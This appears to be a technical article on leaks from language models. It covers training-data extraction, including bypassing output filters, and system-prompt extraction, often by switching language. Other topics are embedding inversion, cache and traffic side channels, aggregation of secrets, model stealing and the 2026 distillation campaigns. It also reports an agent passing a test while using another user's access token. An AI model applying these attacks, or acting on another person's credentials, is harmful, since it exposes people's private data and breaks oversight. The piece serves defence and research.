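| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table does not rank the models by how much they had memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each one, partly to get past output filters, and report a single run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% reflects its refusals at least as much as what it had memorised. It was also inconsistent, sometimes granting a request that it had refused earlier.

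Harry Potter was also easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open-weight model was already known to memorise heavily, and even so, most of their runs recovered 10% or less. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reproduced more than 94% of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

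### When a match is evidence of memorisation

That check matters because a good language model can predict some text it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier demonstration in which an optimised prompt made Llama 2 output a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method produced a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained. Producing the Gretzky quotation this way was therefore no evidence that the model had memorised it.

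They argue that a model's reproduction of its training text is evidence of memorisation only if the model reproduces comparable text from outside its training data less often. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With endings of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate based on the newer passages was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. With endings of 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match behind the 0.04% was text that had in fact been in the training data.

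The comparison can also supply a threshold for the probabilistic test. A tester measures p for many passages outside the training data, sets the threshold so that only a small chosen share of them exceed it, and counts a training passage as memorised if its p is above the threshold. The hard part is finding outside passages that resemble the training passages in source, style and length.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) seems to count against treating extraction as evidence at all. Researchers removed every exact occurrence of 1,000 memorised passages from the training data and trained the model again, and the new model still completed a significant fraction of them. Cooper and colleagues reply that work of this kind overlooks near-duplicates. That is a plausible explanation here, because many of the passages were software licences, which exist in many slightly different copies, and the new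 model could still have learned the text from those.

A model can memorise text that is impractical to extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the earlier book. Only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. They counted a passage as memorised if the model's probability of producing it in one try was above about 10⁻²¹, the highest value for the later novel's own prose. At that probability, producing the passage would take longer than the age of the universe, even at 1,000 tries a second. The 12.3% figure is therefore the relevant one for leaks, though the 68.5% may matter for copyright.

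### Leaks without an attack

Most users never try to extract anything. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often three fully open models reproduced training text anyway, by searching the complete training data for every output. They counted outputs that shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the data:

| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
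|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The highest figure comes from OLMo 3 32B running without a prompt. Most of the long matches in that setting were boilerplate such as licences, code and page templates, which are seldom sensitive. But not all the reproduced text was boilerplate. Without a prompt, 6.6% of the model Comma's outputs reproduced passages that occurred only once in its training data, compared with 5.1% when it received the start of a document.

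These were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and the prompts were not a sample of real use. The results suggest that ordinary questions rarely elicit long passages of training data. A search for 50-token runs would also miss a leaked phone number because it is much shorter.

### Fine-tuning on confidential files

A file server can check a user's permissions before opening a document, but a model's weights carry no permissions for individual facts. Once a company has fine-tuned a model on its confidential files, every user of the model can query everything it learned from them. If the files included the salary list, an intern has the same access to it as the finance director. The company can train the model to refuse questions about pay, but this doesn't guarantee that it will always refuse.

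In Noor and colleagues' experiment, values that appeared once in the data rarely came out of the model. But important facts tend to recur in company files. A customer's phone number may appear in twenty support tickets, and a takeover target's name in every memo about the deal. The attacker in the experiment also knew the text that came before the secret. A stranger would probably not know that text, but an employee who has seen the company's forms and templates might.

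The simplest precaution is to fine-tune only on material that every user is allowed to read. A company can also train a separate model for each group of people with the same access, though this costs more. Or it can leave confidential files out of training and have software fetch them at run time, after checking the user's permissions.

### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker only wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on the notes of its HIV patients, knowing that somebody's notes were included reveals the diagnosis. The attack uses the model's loss, which is usually lower on examples it was trained on. A low loss could also mean that the text is easy to predict, so attackers often compare it with the loss of a similar model that wasn't trained on the record.

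Success at membership inference is a poor predictor of extraction. In Noor and colleagues' tests, one method distinguished training examples from others with an AUROC above 0.96 for several models. The same method's AUROC for predicting which training examples would be extracted was 0.54, barely better than chance. A company that wants to know whether its model leaks secrets has to try extracting them.

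### Removing duplicates and filtering outputs

Because repetition drives memorisation, developers remove duplicate documents before training. *FictionalQA* reports that careful removal lowers memorisation and often improves the model. But removing duplicate documents doesn't remove a phone number that appears in twenty different support tickets, so the model may still memorise it.

Another approach is to leave some tokens out of the loss, so that the model never learns a complete passage. *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion weights trained this way. Neither showed word-for-word memorisation of test passages that had appeared up to 128 times in training. However, the method offers no mathematical guarantee, and a model could still memorise a short secret if none of its tokens happened to be skipped.

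Output filters compare a model's answer with protected text and block close matches. They need a list of what to protect, which is feasible for published books but harder for secrets. Ahmed and colleagues bypassed the filters they encountered, and *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that information may remain recoverable even when exact reproduction is impossible. A filter that blocks a confidential memo may still let through an accurate summary of it.

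### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let A be the training method, which involves some randomness. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and at ε = 0 and δ = 0 the example makes no difference. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. Suppose a model trained without Anna's record would produce her phone number with a probability of one in a million. Adding her record can multiply that probability by at most e⁵, or about 148, and δ allows another 10 in a million, so the probability can rise to at most about 158 in a million.

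The usual training method, DP-SGD, changes each training step in two ways. It computes the gradient for every example separately and shrinks any that is longer than a limit C, so no single example can move the weights very far. It then adds random noise in proportion to C, which hides each example's contribution among the others.

None of the 9,600 extraction attempts by Noor and colleagues succeeded when this method was used, even for secrets repeated 50 times. Shrinking the gradients without adding noise was unreliable. It cut Llama's extraction rate from 95% to 39% for secrets repeated 20 times. For secrets repeated 50 times, Llama's rate was 100% and Gemma-3's rate went up.

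The experiment showed stronger protection than the theory guarantees. The guarantee covers a single example. If the training data contains k copies of a secret, the standard bound replaces ε with kε. With two copies, the limit on Anna's number rises to about 2%, and with three it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. A company can instead define the guarantee to cover all the records about one person, but that requires more noise.

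Noise also makes the model less accurate. The table shows its accuracy on a standard test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 33%.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Shrinking only | Differential privacy, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

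VaultGemma performed no better than guessing. Its pretraining had also used differential privacy, which protects the pretraining data but not data a company adds later. Larger models might lose less performance, but this study didn't test any.

### Combining two models

Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, propose a method that avoids most of this loss. They divide the confidential data in two, fine-tune one model on each half and combine the models' predictions for every token. A secret in one half is absent from the other model's fine-tuning data, so the combination should produce only tokens that are likely under both models.

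The obvious way to combine the two models, taking the lower of their probabilities for each token and rescaling the results to add up to 1, can leave a memorised secret far too likely. Suppose there are ten possible next tokens. One model has memorised the secret and gives the correct token 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, while the other model gives all ten 0.1. The lower values are 0.1 for the correct token and 0.01 for each of the rest, so after rescaling the correct token has 0.1/0.19 = 0.53. This happens because memorising the secret lowered the first model's probabilities for the other tokens.

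Segal and colleagues therefore first divide each model's probabilities by their geometric mean. The first model's values become 58 for the secret and 0.64 for each of the others, and the second model's all become 1. The lower of the two models' values is now 1 for the secret and 0.64 for each of the others. After rescaling, the secret's share is 1/(1 + 9 × 0.64), or 0.15, close to the 0.1 it would have in a model not trained on it.

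They also keep only the ten most important changes that fine-tuning made to each model's predictions, and reset the rest to the original model's predictions. The two models then differ on at most 20 tokens, which makes the provable limit much tighter.

In a test with names and ten-digit identity numbers, an attacker recovered 73% of the numbers from an unprotected model, 15% with the simple minimum and under 0.1% with the full method. The protected system predicted unseen text at least as accurately as the unprotected model. This comparison slightly favours the protected system, because the unprotected model was trained on only half the data, for 50 passes to encourage memorisation.

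The proof assumes that each secret, or anything equivalent to it, is in only one half. A phone number that appears in twenty support tickets will probably be in both, so the company would have to group related records before dividing them. The method also protects only the combined output, so someone who obtained the weights could query each model separately.

### Unlearning and its reversal

The sure way to remove a secret from a model is to repeat the full training without it. Unlearning methods try to get the same result with less computation by adjusting the existing weights until the model no longer produces the secret. However, the secret may still be stored in the weights.

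Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, taught small models the email addresses of people in a public collection of company emails, then trained them on unrelated text until many of the addresses were hard to elicit. Further fine-tuning, without any of the real private records, raised the share of addresses the researchers could recover by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models. In one comparison, recovery rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had once learned the addresses but did not rise in a matching model that had never seen them, so the fine-tuning must have revived something already in the weights.

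The effect was much weaker after explicit unlearning than after ordinary forgetting, which is evidence that unlearning does more than hide the information. But Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning reversed apparent unlearning.

Fine-tuning can also bring back text that a commercial model has been trained to withhold. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that recovered parts of *New York Times* articles by fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports a far larger effect, with fine-tuned models reproducing up to 85–90% of some books from plot summaries.

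Cooper makes a convincing case against that percentage. The measure counts matches as short as five words, whereas the usual threshold of 50 tokens is about 37 words, and the summaries supplied many of the words. The study did not run the same test on books published after the models' training. When its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on invented stories instead of real books, the measure still gave 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result they described as near-zero extraction. The long matches are better evidence. For *Life of Pi*, the longest run of matching words rose from about 15 before fine-tuning to more than 300 afterwards, which coincidence can't explain.

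A developer that removes a secret from a model should therefore test the model again after fine-tuning it on harmless data. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or publishes the weights, its customers can run the same test.

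## Confidential material a model can reach while it runs

In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents for a model at run time. This lets an organisation give the model private knowledge without putting any of it in the weights.

### How retrieval works

The software splits each document into passages. An embedding model converts every passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents its meaning, and the software stores these in an index. When a user asks a question, the software embeds the question too and looks for the passages with the most similar embeddings. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between embeddings a and b:

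cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For example, if each embedding had only two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96 to a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 to one at (1, 0), so the first passage would rank higher. The software pastes the top few passages into the prompt with the system prompt and the question. Many assistants also save notes, called memories, from earlier conversations and retrieve them in much the same way.

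Nothing in the formula depends on who is asking, so other software has to enforce permissions.

### Permissions that get lost

When software copies files into an index, it also has to copy their permissions and keep those permissions up to date. If it reads the files through an administrator's account and skips this step, any employee can search confidential files such as the salary list.

Restrictions can also fail because of a software bug. In January 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot was summarising emails labelled confidential, although companies had set policies to exclude them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that the bug affected the Sent and Drafts folders and that a fix began to roll out in early February. Microsoft said in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* that nobody had gained access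 to anything they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, since users had written the emails themselves, but the policies were meant to keep this text out of Copilot.

Text that a model derives from a document needs the same permissions as the document. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that extracted short facts from users' notes. If Alice noted that she was meeting Mallory, the system stored the meeting as a fact without an owner, and facts without an owner were visible to everyone. The developers caught the bug before it exposed any outside user, and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner's name to each fact.

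*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found similar gaps in a working shared-memory service that divides agents into groups. About 44% of searches from outside a group returned the group's record. An agent that knew a record's identifier could also fetch the record directly, even when its trust level should have prevented this.

An agent may act on the wrong person's data without anyone noticing if tests check only whether it finished the task. In *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), agents shared a memory that held several users' login details. In 29 runs, an agent passed the official test of its task while using another user's access token. This happened mainly when the memory lacked the user's own login for an app and contained exactly one belonging to someone else.

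### Turning embeddings back into text

An attacker who obtains embeddings and knows which embedding model produced them can often reconstruct the original text. This puts text at risk even when organisations delete it and keep only the embeddings, as some do on the assumption that nobody can read a list of numbers.

The best-known method, vec2text, uses two trained models. The first makes an initial guess at the text, which the attacker embeds with the same model that produced the stolen embedding. The second compares the two embeddings and writes a better guess. The attacker repeats this until the embeddings stop getting closer. In the strongest result from 2023, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

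Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried vec2text on newer commercial embedding models, with up to five rounds of correction. These are the shares of texts it recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. Each category had 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters:

| Embedding model | General requests | Health-related requests |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open-weight) | 11.1% | 14.8% |
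| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

The health requests may have been easier to reconstruct because many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...". They were not clinical notes, so the 47.4% is not an estimate for medical records. A reconstruction with one wrong word fails the exact-match test, so a failed match can still reveal a great deal.

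The attack is affordable. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) put the price of embedding five million training documents at $35, and Elaasar and Lopes trained both models for OpenAI's embeddings in about 62 hours on five graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) avoids training a separate model for each target and reports a leakage rate above 80% for sensitive information in emails from the energy company Enron. Organisations should therefore protect embeddings as carefully as the text they came from.

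### System prompts

A system prompt has to be in the model's input to have any effect, so a user may be able to get the model to repeat it. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models, with instructions never to reveal it. An AI agent guided by a researcher then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code.

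It succeeded with 296 of them. Of the other 67, the researchers discarded 17 and still had 50 pending, so these are not known to be secure. More than half of the successful attacks involved switching to another language, most often French. A single success was enough to count, and many of the models were small or specialised, so the result doesn't show that a leading model would reveal its prompt to anyone who asks.

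Deployed products are also vulnerable to prompt leaking. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. On each platform, between 81% and 93.5% of the applications leaked their system prompts. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions to keep the prompt secret. Yang and colleagues found that as a model begins its answer, its attention tends to shift from such instructions to the attacker's request.

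The damage from a leak depends on what the developer put in the prompt. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, which would help a competitor copy it. Only 4.7% exposed private documents, and 1.6% exposed access keys or similar secrets. One popular travel planner's prompt contained a working key to a mapping service. Serpa and colleagues cite the security organisation OWASP, which advises developers to keep passwords and keys out of system prompts and not to rely on those prompts to enforce security.

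### What timing and traffic reveal

Providers save computing power by storing intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt. If a later prompt begins the same way, the first token of the answer arrives sooner. When customers share this cache, one of them can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text, and learn from the response time whether the guess was right.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in autumn 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven of those eight shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

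An intermediary can undo such a fix. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept customers' caches separate when customers connected directly. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers through one account, sent its users' requests under its own shared credentials, so each provider treated them all as one customer. One user's cached text then sped up another user's requests or showed up in them at all three providers, though in only 4.8% of attempts at OpenAI. The separation returned when users supplied their own provider accounts. Fahey's test prompts shared their first 3,891 tokens with the victim's, so the tests showed that the leak exists but not that a stranger could reconstruct an unknown prompt.

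Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but each encrypted piece is larger than the original by a constant amount. An eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same café wifi, can record these sizes and the time between pieces without having an account.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise a conversation's subject from these records. They asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version many times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, the best classifiers scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the subject) with recall (the share of conversations on the subject that are flagged).

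They also projected the results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one. For the same 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 20% of the relevant conversations with 100% precision. This projection is much less certain than the basic finding. A classifier that made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1 in 3,900, at 95% confidence. On such a network, that rate would produce about 13 false alarms for every correct detection.

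Providers can add random padding to each piece, which lowered one model's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. By November 2025, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed fixes, while some other providers had declined to do so or had not replied. All the measurements were made before the fixes.

### Facts that nobody was cleared to know

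All these leaks expose something that already exists in a file, a prompt or a conversation. But an assistant can also combine harmless facts into a sensitive one, which security specialists call aggregation. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) mentions an example from 1951, when an exercise reproduced most of a classified list of military units from public sources alone. A US government rule, *Compilation* (2013) in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals separately.

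Suppose a company is secretly planning to buy a competitor, Kestrel Foods, and any employee can read these three documents:

- A room booking lists Kestrel's finance director as a visitor for "Project Heron".
- A purchase order pays a law firm for advice on merger approval for Project Heron.
- A staffing memo freezes hiring at the Leeds warehouse until Project Heron completes on 1 March.

An employee asks the assistant why the Leeds warehouse isn't hiring. The search finds the memo, then the other two documents because they mention the same project. The assistant answers that the company is buying Kestrel Foods and expects to complete the deal on 1 March. The employee was allowed to read all three documents, so a permission check would have approved them.

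A determined employee could have worked this out without an assistant, but only by finding the three documents among thousands. The company also cannot review every combination in advance, because 10,000 documents form about 167 billion sets of three.

Sensitivity labels don't solve this either. According to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026), files that Microsoft 365 Copilot has created since July 2026 inherit the highest sensitivity label among their sources. A report on the Kestrel purchase drawn from a room booking and a staffing memo would therefore get only the higher of those two labels.

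*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 288 invented cases to measure how often an assistant reveals a secret that emerges only when separate facts are combined. In one case, a user mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, and a directory entry in a third shows that the code stands for a counselling programme. The assistant later had to do an ordinary task that didn't require the secret, under instructions not to volunteer private facts unnecessarily. Across six memory systems, it stated the complete secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9–13.9% of cases. When it received the full history, it did so in 22.9% of cases. The main experiment used a small model, so the rates may not carry over to leading models.

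In some of these cases, removing the identifiers that connected the facts changed whether the model stated the secret, even though the facts remained visible. In the merger example, the name "Project Heron" connects the facts. The company could let only the deal team see documents that contain that name, or have each department use a different name for the project.

Aggregation is harder to prevent when the facts are spread across several agents. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave each agent one table of harmless data and gave an attacker the right plan for combining the tables. Two of the three models tested blocked only 31–39% of sensitive requests when they were only reasoning step by step. Asking the agents to consider what the questioner might be piecing together raised blocking to 89–97% across the models, but they completed only 53–62%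 of harmless tasks, compared with 65–76% under the lighter defences. When agents shared their records of past questions and each had a veto, they blocked 86–90% of sensitive requests and completed 66–70% of harmless tasks.

### Checking permission before retrieval

When a secret is contained in a single document, the most reliable control is to search only the passages that the user is allowed to read, because the model cannot reveal a passage that never enters its prompt.

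Asking a model to enforce access rules is much less reliable than checking a permission list. In *ARBITER* (2025), a system that used language models to decide who could access what was right 85% of the time. A lookup gives the same answer every time, so its accuracy depends only on the list.

A low leak rate can also be misleading if the model rarely had access to the secret. In *MemArena* (2026), memory assistants received 5,475 requests they should have denied, and they did not reveal the secret in response to 4,202 of them. In the one system where the researchers could trace the search, the conversation containing the secret was missing from the top ten results for 76.7% of the questions. Better search could therefore make such an assistant leak more.

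An access check has to cover everyone who will see the model's output. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, use the example of Alice asking an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. The software should retrieve only what both of them are allowed to read, or ask Alice's permission to use anything else. This would also protect Alice if Bob's email contained a malicious instruction to encode a revenue figure in a proposed meeting date.

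### Separate customers, logs and retention

A provider that serves several organisations can give each one its own index, memory and cache. *MemLeak*, a study described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), traced leaks between users to searches over a shared store. In its experiments, dividing the store, filtering by owner and checking who owned the results each blocked these leaks.

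Investigators can use logs of each user's questions and the passages the software retrieved to work out who saw a leaked document. The logs can also reveal a user who is collecting pieces of a secret. But logs that contain whole conversations are valuable to an attacker.

The consulting firm McKinsey had a very large store of confidential material behind Lilli, its internal assistant. In February 2026, an AI agent run by the security company CodeWall used ordinary SQL injection to break into Lilli's database in under two hours. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the agent gained access to 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 confidential files and 3.68 million passages prepared for retrieval. It could also have rewritten 95 system prompts, silently changing the answers that consultants received. According to the software company Traefik, McKinsey fixed the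 flaws within hours and said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data.

Deleting old conversations limits what a break-in can expose. If an assistant handles 100,000 messages a day, the company will have 36.5 million stored after a year, but only 3 million if it deletes them after 30 days. The record of who retrieved which document is shorter, and the company can keep it for longer.

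### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

Retrieval software can check permissions for each passage, but a fine-tuned model can't. Bhatt and colleagues would therefore give such a model only to people who may read every file used to train it. Suppose all 100 employees can read 40 files, and ten managers can read another 460. A model trained on the 40 files can serve everyone, while one trained on all 500 can serve only the managers. To choose between them, Bhatt and colleagues count the permitted pairs of reader and file, which come to 4,000 for the first model and 5,000 for the second. Finding the best grouping in a large company is computationally hard, so they use a shortcut. Microsoft offers a version of this shortcut in Copilot Tuning.

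Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches a model a company's specialist knowledge more effectively, and it shortens prompts, which makes the model cheaper to run. But they leave open what to do when permissions change. If an employee loses access to one training file, the company has to stop that employee from using the model or train another without the file, since unlearning may leave traces of the file in the weights.

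With an index, the company can change the permission or delete the passages and their embeddings, and the next search will not find them. Content from the document may remain in saved memories, logs and reports that the assistant wrote from it. To withdraw the document fully, the company needs a record of which sources went into each of these.

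## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Anyone who sells access to a model reveals its answers, and every answer contains some information about the model's weights. Customers can use the answers to calculate the weights of a simple model exactly. They can't do this with a large language model, but a competitor can collect enough of its answers to train another model to behave similarly.

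### Solving for the weights

A bank might use logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. From d features of the applicant, x₁ to x_d, the model computes a probability

p = σ(w·x + b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

A customer who sees p can undo the function σ:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Every query therefore gives one linear equation. The model has d weights and the constant b, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them.

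A customer can perfectly copy a logistic regression model with two features in three queries. For example, if the input (0, 0) returns 0.269, then b = log(0.269/0.731) = −1. If (1, 0) returns 0.731, then w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2. If (0, 1) returns 0.182, then w₂ + b = −1.5, so w₂ = −0.5. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues described this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), and used it and related methods to copy models hosted by Amazon and BigML.

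Rounding the probabilities protects the model very little. With two decimal places, the customer in the example would calculate w₁ as 1.99 instead of 2. A service that returns only "yes" or "no" is harder to copy, because the attacker has to search for inputs where the answer changes. The attacker can still find w and b up to a common factor, which is enough to reproduce every decision.

### One layer of a commercial language model

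Large language models have far too many weights for this method, but their last layer is also linear. It computes the logits z for all possible next tokens as

z = Wh

where h is a list of k numbers from the layer below and W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The number k is called the hidden dimension. It is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens.

Every possible z is a combination of the k columns of W. If k were 1 and the vocabulary had three tokens, one prompt might give the logits (1, 2, 3) and another (2, 4, 6), but no prompt could give (1, 0, 5). If an attacker puts the logits from many prompts side by side in a matrix, the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent columns, rises with each new prompt until it reaches k and then stops. Rounding errors make the exact rank hard to determine, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in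 the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the columns spread in each direction.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method against real services in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The services returned only the log-probabilities of the top few tokens, rather than all the logits, but they let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers used the bias to lift other tokens into the top few, then subtracted it from the results, reconstructing the full list of logits a few tokens at a time.

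"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. The paper also found the hidden dimension of the more widely used gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. After learning of the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped customers from combining logit bias with log-probabilities in the way the attack required, which also took a useful feature away from some honest customers.

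The attack recovers only the last layer, which is not enough to run the model. In a model with 70 billion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, that layer holds about 410 million weights, or 0.6% of the total.

### Training on the answers

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers, so it doesn't require recovering the teacher's weights. Unlike stealing the weight file, distillation doesn't yield the teacher itself, because the student has its own weights and may have a quite different structure.

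In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives token i the probability qᵢ and the student gives it pᵢ, training minimises

−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A customer who sees only text can use the ordinary training loss, −log p for each token the teacher chose. Over many answers this averages out to the same formula, because the teacher chooses token i in a share qᵢ of cases. Withholding probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but does not prevent it.

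A few thousand of a model's answers can be enough to be useful for training another model. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

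Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer, are especially valuable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a student model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the whole problem in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰), so if it learns only from whether its final answers are right, it will rarely have a success to learn from. A trace shows it every step, and if training on traces raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it will solve 36% of such problems. Reinforcement learning can then improve it much faster. A distiller can therefore skip the early rounds of a similar cycle described by the think tank CNAS (2026), in which each round of training lets a model learn from harder problems in the next.

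Distillation is also a normal way to build AI systems, and leading developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said AI companies generally do this to each other. The dispute is mostly about distilling another company's models without permission, through deception or on a large scale.

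### The campaigns of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers mostly wanted Claude's skills in coding, using tools and working as an agent. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

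Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers got access through resellers that control large networks of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

OpenAI and Google reported similar attacks that month. Google's example, which Lawfare cites, involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. On 23 April, Kratsios issued a White House memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. He conceded that the resulting models do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also promised that the government would share information with American developers and help them coordinate, as ASIS International reported.

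The campaigns grew anyway. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these counts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June and July |

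Anthropic says that some of these exchanges were requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers, which the companies secretly forwarded to Claude, rather than questions written for training. It also says that Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers as if Moonshot's Kimi model had written them. Forwarding requests gives a distiller realistic questions as well as good answers, but it sends customers' text to a company they never chose to deal with.

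On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint advisory AA26-251A. According to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused these companies of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. Moonshot alone had allegedly distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

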